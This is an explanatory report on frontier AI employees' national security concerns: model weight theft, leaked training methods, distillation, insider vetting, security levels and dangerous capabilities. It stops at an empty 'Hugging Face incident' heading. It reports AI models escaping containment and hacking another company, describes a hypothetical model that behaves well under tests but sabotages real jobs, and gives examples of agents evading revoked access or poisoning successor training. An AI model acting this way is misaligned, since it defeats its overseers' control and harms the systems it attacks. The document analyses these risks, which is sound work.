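# National security concerns that employees of frontier AI companies hold about their own employers

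## What are these concerns, and who holds them?

Some current and former employees of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, believe that these companies are putting national security at risk. They fear that a foreign state will steal the technology, that the AI itself will prove dangerous or get out of control, or that armed forces and governments will misuse it. TIME reported in March 2024 that employees had privately shared worries about theft and control with Gladstone AI, a company that studied AI risks for the US State Department. By July 2026, much of this concern was public. More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

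### From training to release

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse. The term has no exact boundary. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), defines large developers by computing power and revenue. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while amending the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The group is small however it is defined, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

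That cost estimate comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which also describes how the work proceeds. Staff collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from that data. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, and staff alternate between refining and testing until it meets their specifications. Engineers combine it with other software, such as content filters and web access, and deploy it. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer.

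Employees of frontier AI companies see a model's new abilities before anyone else does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a document on that model's abilities and risks, gives the dates for one case. After signs of unusual strength appeared during training, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first of the kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It then gave staff access to an early version on February 24, 2026, and published the card six weeks later, on April 7. The model could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that were unknown to their makers. Even in April, only a small number of partners received it, for defensive work.

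Stix and colleagues expected this gap to widen. They reasoned that a model that can do AI research is worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product, so some systems might only ever be used internally. In November 2026 staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models in-house, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios. Staff said they doubted that the models were safe to release, which is a different reason from the one Stix and colleagues gave.

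Governments get some early access to AI models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations and other outside groups for testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

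In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the Trump administration asked for up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A classified benchmark determines which models the order covers (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). If the full 30 days had applied to Mythos Preview, counting back from April 7, federal agencies would have received it on March 8, twelve days after Anthropic's staff did.

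The public has less information. The White House had completed its voluntary testing framework by August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by October 13, when Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that neither policymakers nor the public can see enough of the models in use inside the companies to measure the risks, let alone govern them.

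### Five terms

A model is a network of connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers. A toy model that prices flats might add 4,000 euros for each square metre and subtract 1,000 for each year of age. Those two numbers are its weights, and anyone who copies them can price flats as well as the person who worked them out. A frontier model has vastly more weights, but a thief who copies the file containing them also has the model. The thief still needs chips to run it, but not the months of training.

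Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. Suppose a team discovers that it can train a model with half as many chips by saving the hardest examples for last. That discovery fits in a sentence, so an engineer who changes jobs can take it to a new employer without copying anything.

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. For example, a student model might learn from a stronger model's 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.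 Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that it cannot directly advance the frontier. It can, however, spread frontier abilities quickly.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot reliably stop. For example, after an engineer revokes a software agent's access to a server, the agent might find an old password and carry on from another machine. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path back. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control that results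 in injury or major property damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two employees can therefore use the term for very different events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. An episode like that can meet the European definition but fall far short of Bengio and colleagues' definition.

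In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. For example, a model might find a way to cut a three-month training run to two months, and its successor, arriving sooner, would then look for another way to shorten training. Anthropic watches for the point when AI would compress two years of progress into one. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached that point, but was less confident in that judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

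### When a worry concerns national security

A concern about an AI company is a national security concern if the problem could benefit a hostile state, could cause harm on the scale of an attack, or involves the government's own use of force and surveillance. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose is a product safety failure, and training a model on novels without paying the novelists is an ethical and legal issue. Both may be serious, but neither meets these criteria.

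Anthropic treats distillation as a national security concern as well as a commercial one. Using fake accounts to copy its models breaks its terms of service, which by itself is a legal matter. But Anthropic argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign governments could build them into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, since it lost business to the copying and uses the argument to support chip export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

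There is no agreed figure for the scale of an attack. Anthropic's compliance rules list more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage as examples of large-scale harm. Some insiders have much worse in mind. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced in full by TIME, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A disaster of that size would be global rather than national, but it would plainly do more harm than an attack.

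Politicians disagree about national security as a reason for regulation. Tom's Hardware reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security". In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the employees' statement and the escapes of AI models that summer as grounds for mandatory rules on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

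### Three families of concern, and how they collide

Theft by foreign states covers the exfiltration of weights and algorithmic secrets by hackers or insiders, as well as large-scale distillation. The harm comes from who obtains the model. A model can also be dangerous in the hands of its own developer or an ordinary customer. Someone may use it to design a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or it may cause damage without being instructed to. Use by armed forces and governments raises concerns about what a lawful customer wants to do with the model. That was the issue when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons.

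One concern doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Stix and colleagues describe a developer whose internal systems speed up its research so much, and so far out of sight, that the company gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. The developer itself would hold that power, but the concern is closest to the one about government use, since both are fears of unchecked power.

The families of concerns can also conflict. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, just as its security engineers learn that a foreign intelligence service is probing the network. They limit access to forty people, move the weights to an isolated cluster and cancel a visit by outside testers. These are sound steps against theft. In April one of the forty, a safety researcher, finds that the model passes its safety tests but sabotages some jobs that don't look like tests. Her managers think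 she has misread the logs. Nobody outside the company can settle the disagreement, because the measures against theft also keep out the testers. If the managers let the testers in, the intelligence service could attack their ten laptops too.

These employees might turn to the government instead. Stix and colleagues suggest that a developer share information about its internal systems with the government in return for help with security. But a coworker who fears military use would see this as bringing the model closer to the agencies that should not have it.

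### Who is speaking

Much of what employees can see depends on their job. Security engineers guard the networks and know where the defences are weak, but they may know little about how a model behaves. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Capability researchers make models stronger, so they are the first to notice when progress speeds up, and they know the algorithmic secrets that a spy would want. Senior scientists can see the work of different teams and change decisions, but they also have the most invested in the company's success. Former staff can often speak more freely, but their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave.

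People from several of these groups have gone public. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The Irish Times recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the technology, and that others followed with their own statements. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to slow down. Pamela Mishkin, who had already left OpenAI, announced a group to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments.

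The employees who voice these concerns may not be typical. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported resignations and public warnings but added that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great damage.

These employees do not speak for their employers. Hubinger's estimate is personal, while Anthropic's official view, in the system card, was that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. The two are compatible because Hubinger's estimate covers a decade of future systems and the system card's covers a single model. But in the same document, the company calls it "alarming" that the world is heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

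Employees' views are harder to separate from company positions when the employee is an executive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the employees' statement, and it is unclear whether his signature commits the company. OpenAI responded to the same statement in its own name. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company as believing that the world may at some point need to pace AI, meaning deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities advance. OpenAI's position leaves open when that would be.

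### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Heads of three developers sign a statement on extinction risk | TIME |
| March 2024 | Gladstone AI publishes its report for the State Department | TIME |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| February 2026 | Researchers leave OpenAI and Anthropic amid public warnings | Axios |
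| February 23, 2026 | Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of illicit distillation | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Tom's Hardware |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic publishes the Claude Mythos Preview system card | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing | CAISI |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs the order on early access to frontier models | Cameron |
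| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack | The Irish Times |
| July 28, 2026 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Fortune |
| August 2026 | The White House confirms that its voluntary testing framework is complete | Stanciuc |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns; Dario Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace | The Irish Times |
| November 24, 2026 | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models | Daily Sabah |

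## Why do employees think foreign states could steal the technology?

A frontier AI developer could have its best model stolen without noticing, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Employees who worry about this have mostly told outsiders about weak defences, such as security flaws that went unfixed for months. They have given very little first-hand testimony about actual thefts. Most of their testimony became public through two investigations by Gladstone AI.

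### The two Gladstone investigations

The first investigation began in a State Department bureau that deals with nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone, a four-person firm, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had previously run an AI company, wrote the 247-page report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

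*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. Only some were company employees; the rest came from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing providers, AI safety organisations and the security profession. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview about the study, Jeremie Harris said the team had looked for every main group with informed opinions, including people sceptical of AI risk. At the companies, the team spoke to executives and to policy, safety and capabilities staff. Government experts on weapons of mass destruction then checked the analysis for flaws. These interviews are a sensible way to collect arguments, but they can't show how common a worry is among employees, because the team chose whom to ask.

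The 2024 report relied on what staff said in private. According to a passage quoted by TIME, many technical employees judged that security at many frontier companies could not resist a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. The report inferred that, unless the companies received direct government support, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already". It urged the government to impose interim safeguards and export controls, and later to create an agency to license frontier development. The State Department said the views were the authors' own.

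The brothers gave more detail to The Washington Times (2024) that June. Jeremie Harris described researchers taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. Edouard Harris repeated an insider's story about a security official who saw no need to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the company's work had appeared. The story is third-hand, but the reasoning it describes is poor, since a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, and the State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources it might consult. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

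The second investigation, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), examined what it would take to protect a government-backed effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Over twelve months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at AI companies, intelligence professionals, former state hackers and data centre builders. In November 2024 they inspected a working data centre with former special forces operators, who concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for six months or more, and that some variants of the attack would be cheap to prevent. Many technical details are redacted in the published version, but Harris and Harris said an unredacted copy had circulated in the White House (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage,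 Report Says*).

The most specific account of a security failure came from a former OpenAI researcher. The researcher said one flaw gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and a second would have let any employee take weights off the company's servers undetected. The company's testers had found the second flaw and recorded it in internal documents and chat channels. The researcher said security teams and managers knew about both flaws but left them unaddressed for months. The researcher did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

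OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated, and that a committee of its board oversees a rigorous security programme. OpenAI did not deny in its reply that the flaws had existed. The reply and the researcher's account could both be true, since the researcher can't know what the company fixed after they left.

Many of the most striking statements from the two investigations rest on one anonymous person:

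| Claim | Who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models | Company insiders, number not given | Harris and Harris |
| Staff joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab | One researcher | Harris and Harris |
| Two known flaws exposed OpenAI's weights and stayed open for months | One former OpenAI researcher | Harris and Harris |
| A security official dismissed the risk of Chinese theft | One insider, relaying a conversation | The Washington Times |
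| China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers | One former defence official; the authors agree | Harris and Harris |
| China obtained unpublished Google research | One former senior intelligence official | Harris and Harris |
| Attackers stole intellectual property from a US company's AI data centre | Unnamed, from talks with security officials and data centre operators | Perrigo |
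| Security has improved somewhat but could not withstand a state | Several researchers | Harris and Harris |

The first claim is the most serious, and it became stronger between the two reports. The 2024 report said that theft was likely and might already have happened. The 2025 report said that insiders in the same investigation had described regular theft by states, but it named no model, date or company. The joke is even weaker evidence. The researcher who repeated it said that the lab's work was "probably" all being spied on, so it shows only that colleagues shared a suspicion.

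In *On the Gladstone Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, accepted most of the first report's account but thought its evidence would not persuade an informed sceptic. That judgment seems right for the claims of actual theft. The argument that theft would be worthwhile and feasible is stronger because it depends less on anonymous testimony.

### Copied weights

Weights are an attractive target because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on how to protect weights cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could generate a million words for less than seven dollars. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure of the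 network, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

The cost of training has since risen into the billions, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so stealing a model now saves more. A thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because the company can't refuse a dangerous request or close an account when the copy runs on someone else's computers. The Harris brothers told TIME they were struck by how cheaply a person with the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

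Theft could also bring new countries into the competition. Harris and Harris point out that Russia lacks the hardware and talent to train a frontier model but may have enough computers to run one. They argue that a country already competing would immediately erase the victim's lead in basic training by stealing the weights. It might even move ahead by combining the stolen model with its own discoveries.

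That last argument needs qualification because, as Harris and Harris acknowledge, many current systems do better when they get more computing power to work on a problem, so a developer with more chips could still get better results from the same weights. A stolen model also stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can train it further. A single theft would close the gap for a while, but the thief would then have to steal again or keep up by other means.

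The most valuable targets may be unreleased models, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS argues that stolen internal models could strengthen China's armed forces as well as its economy. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it but does not stop a spy who is already inside the network.

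Discoveries made with the models have given foreign states more to steal. In December 2026 US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence and code-breaking, called the discoveries a significant threat, though officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a method of decryption could be more valuable to them than a chatbot.

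Model weights are known to have leaked, but not in the way employees fear. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024, both of which anyone could download from the internet. Harris and Harris list several Chinese operations against American technology companies, including the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to customers' data, but none involved the weights of a frontier model. According to the Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, the December 2026 reporting contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

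The lack of public reports of theft is only weak reassurance, because a victim might not detect a theft, and a company or government that did detect one might keep it secret.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can leave with a method memorized, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and security staff can watch for a transfer that large. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

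Harris and Harris illustrate the value of a stolen insight with invented figures. In their example, a developer using published methods would spend $10 billion to train a certain model, including the cost of the data centre, but could train the same model for $1 billion with the insight. For a country short of advanced chips, the saving in hardware may matter even more than the money. If training is ten times as efficient, 10,000 chips can do work that would otherwise take 100,000.

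A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only one model. Stolen methods can be used in every later model, though the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers before they produce anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security in an internal memo, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that companies should protect both. He thought protection for algorithmic secrets was already overdue, and that protection for weights would take years of preparation.

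There is good evidence that AI companies' secrets circulate outside the companies. The Harris brothers write that they received updates on confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with friends in the industry. They had no espionage training or state backing, so it is reasonable to think that an intelligence service could learn at least as much.

They go further and advise the US government to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret of every American AI company. This is defensible as a planning assumption, but it isn't a finding, and they admit that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. One of their own examples suggests another explanation for Chinese progress. DeepSeek combined three fairly simple techniques that they estimate made its training more than ten times as efficient, and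 then published the techniques. The example supports the claim that a simple idea can be very valuable, but it also shows that Chinese researchers can find such ideas without stealing them.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gotten into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

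Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack* reports that critics saw the company's silence about the breach as careless, while its defenders pointed to its efforts to stop foreign governments from misusing its products. Employees had reason to conclude that if a lone hacker could read the researchers' discussions, a state's hackers probably could have too, although the breach is not evidence of state espionage.

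### Distillation

Distillation requires only a model's answers, so someone can do it without breaking in. Of the ways a company could lose its technology, distillation has drawn the most detailed public accusation, because the company can examine its own customer records.

In the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, each fraudulent account had an average of about 670 exchanges with Claude. The campaigns focused on Claude's most advanced abilities, which are complex reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said he was highly confident in the attribution. The three companies had not responded to Fox News' request for comment.

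According to Klein, the copying helped most with reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a trained model by rewarding good results. This stage requires expensive research, part of which a rival can skip by using a finished model's answers. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic could not measure them precisely. Outsiders would find them even harder to measure, because the three developers also have capable researchers.

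Someone who distills a model still gets less than someone who steals its weights. The student model learns only from the abilities that the stronger model displays, and the developer can block accounts once it detects the pattern. But better security for the weights does nothing to prevent distillation, because the developer is selling the model's answers. The surest protection is not to release the model, since a foreign state could then get it only through spies or insiders.

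Some American commentators connect this kind of copying to military harm. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, alleges that in April 2026 Iran attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI made with stolen US technology. Confirming this would require tracing the software in a weapon to a particular theft and showing that the weapon worked better because of it.

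### Insiders and the vetting of foreign-born staff

An insider can use the access the company granted to copy files, pass on methods or tell a hacker where the defences are weak. In the best-documented case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Harris and Harris had cited the case a year earlier as a theft of AI secrets to benefit Chinese firms.

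A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described what appears to be the same theft, in which an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Such documents could help a rival build the hardware that models run on, which the United States uses export controls to keep scarce in China, though they don't give the thief a model. The speaker chose the example because many people regard Google as a leader in security. If an employee could do this at Google, other companies can hardly assume they are safe.

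Employees may also help a foreign state because they have been threatened. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Chinese government pressures people abroad through their relatives. They said it may begin by limiting a relative's medical care or career and can go as far as imprisonment. It pressures some American citizens of Chinese origin this way, as well as Chinese nationals. A senior researcher at a leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals.

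The paper also recounts a story from one former security official, who was repeating a dormitory supervisor's account. A power cut in Berkeley, California, allegedly left Chinese students in the dormitory in a panic because they had to check in at set times and feared for relatives in China if they failed. The official said "maybe" when giving examples of punishment, such as insulin not arriving. The story suggests what such pressure could look like, but it concerns students and doesn't show how often AI researchers face it.

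Harris and Harris want AI companies to vet staff as thoroughly as a weapons programme would. Investigators would ask where an employee's family lives and check past travel. Security staff would monitor communications and could inspect personal phones. Harris and Harris also recommend an executive order that would let companies hire and dismiss people based on these checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. They do not propose to exclude foreigners. They call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI and want to expand a programme that helps national laboratories employ foreign talent.

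Some vetting is reasonable because a coercive government can put pressure on even a loyal employee through relatives within its reach. A company that never asks about such relatives can't offer the employee help. An engineer who receives a threat might report it if the employer had a trusted person to call and a record of treating such reports kindly.

But family ties are a very crude way to find spies. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them have close relatives in China, and three of those 300 are under pressure to steal. Keeping all 300 away from its best models would restrict 297 people who have done nothing wrong. It would also miss a researcher with no foreign relatives who sells secrets to pay off a debt. Any realistic numbers would lead to the same problem, because most people with family in China are not spies.

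The proposed protection from lawsuits would make such mistakes worse for employees. A researcher could lose their career because of where a parent lives and have little chance to contest it.

Suspicion also hurts the companies, since researchers can leave. Shunyu Yao, who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote in a blog post that disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China was a large part of the reason. Yao was objecting to the company's public language, not a background check, but the post shows that researchers notice how an employer talks about their country. If vetting drives such people out of American companies altogether, they will take with them knowledge that they could pass on in a ten-minute conversation.

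A company can reduce the risk of weight theft a good deal before it asks about anyone's origins or family. The second flaw that the former OpenAI researcher described would have let any employee remove the weights, and fixing it would have stopped a bribed American as well as a coerced Chinese engineer. RAND notes that most people who work with a model don't need to read its full weights, so a company can give them tools that let them use the model but not copy it. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because researchers need to understand the methods to do their jobs. The argument for vetting is strongest for these researchers, but losing a good one also does the most harm.

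### The five security levels

Insiders who call security inadequate can use a common scale, from a 2024 RAND report, to specify which attackers it should withstand. For the report, Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, listed the ways each group might reach the model weights, and asked the experts how likely each attempt was to work. They then described the defences a company would need against each group.

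| Level | The defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. A capable intelligence service runs many operations at once, and a company at SL4 should withstand most of them. SL5 is for a target that the service wants above almost anything else. Harris and Harris believe superintelligence would be such a target.

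The boundaries between attacker groups are less clear in practice. RAND describes the groups as points along a continuum, and intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that criminal groups often receive training or support from states. An attacker who appears to be at SL3 may therefore have SL4 skills.

SL5 is very demanding because a company would have to keep weights on a completely isolated network, inspect devices routinely and verify important hardware. A former operative of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told Harris and Harris that even people who know cybersecurity underestimate the difficulty. The requirements also conflict with how AI companies earn money. RAND observes that customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any time, which limits how far the developer can isolate it.

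RAND's scale covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights but not algorithmic secrets, which is a large gap given what employees fear. A company could reach SL5 and still lose its methods to someone who persuades a researcher to describe them.

### Where the companies stand

By 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies that included commitments on information security, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. These policies state what the companies intend to do, so they don't show whether the defences work.

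The insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed that year thought security had improved somewhat since 2024 but was still far too weak to resist a state. A security expert who worked with the companies estimated that the next generation of models could already need SL4, which would take at least 18 to 24 months and a massive investment to reach. SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) called the American approach to protecting advanced AI dangerously inadequate. Nevo argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for faster progress now that defence and other important sectors were coming to depend on AI.

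In December 2026, twenty months after the second Gladstone report, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, and therefore short of SL4. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The assessments did not cover Google DeepMind or Meta.

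The finding rests on named as well as anonymous sources. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic had acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

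This admission is much better evidence than the stories of regular theft, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own defences, although Anthropic softened the admission by including its competitors. Employees therefore have good reason to say that a determined state could steal their company's models, whether or not any state has yet done so.

Both companies say they are working on the problem. OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. Anthropic said that defending the most powerful models is a matter of national security and requires cooperation with the government. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the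 rules for computers used in development, according to ynet.

Larger security improvements would slow the work down more. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She also wanted the government to share classified assessments of the threat, since the companies cannot discover on their own everything that foreign services can do. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "could do a lot more" and "should frankly be required to".

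## Why do employees see the models themselves as a security threat?

A frontier AI developer could keep every file safe from spies and still endanger national security because of what its models can do. Employees who worry about this point to misuse, in which a model gives an attacker serious help with breaking into computers or making a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which a model does damage that nobody asked for. A company can limit misuse by vetting customers and refusing dangerous requests, but neither measure helps if a model misbehaves during the company's own tests.

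### Help for attackers

To carry out a serious cyberattack, a hacker must find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and usually combine several flaws to reach anything important. Each step takes skill, and models now supply much of it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that Anthropic's Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", which shows how to exploit a flaw, but that only the company's Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. With a Mythos model, a criminal gang that RAND would place at SL3 might attempt operations that once needed a state's hackers.

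OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly but give the strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such limits delay wider access to these abilities, though perhaps not for long. A week earlier, OpenAI had predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including ones anyone can download, would soon have abilities comparable to its own.

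There is less public evidence about biological weapons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, mentioned engineered pathogens as a risk of future AI but gave no details (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus. This suggests that AI can help experts who have a laboratory, but it doesn't show that an amateur could do the same, since someone still has to turn a design into a living virus. If AI did remove that obstacle, the harm would be harder to undo than a hack, because vaccines can't be sent out overnight the way software repairs can.

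### Damage that nobody ordered

Insiders treat a model that escapes during a test as a national security threat even if it isn't working for an enemy, partly because the victim suffers the same break-in either way and may not be able to tell who was responsible. Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI did not discover until four days later that its own models were responsible. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its government might have blamed the United States during those four days.

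A model that works inside a company has some of the access that makes a human insider dangerous. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a model that does AI research could manipulate safety studies, put weaknesses into code or poison the data used to train its successor. The company would have much the same problem whether a spy had tampered with the model or the model was misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developer did not intend.

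Pachocki expects misuse and loss of control to become hard to tell apart, because a very capable agent trained to do harm and ordered to attack is likely to go beyond what its operator intended. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Ball's scenario is speculative, and the better evidence for loss of control comes from OpenAI's network in the summer of 2026.

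### The Hugging Face incident

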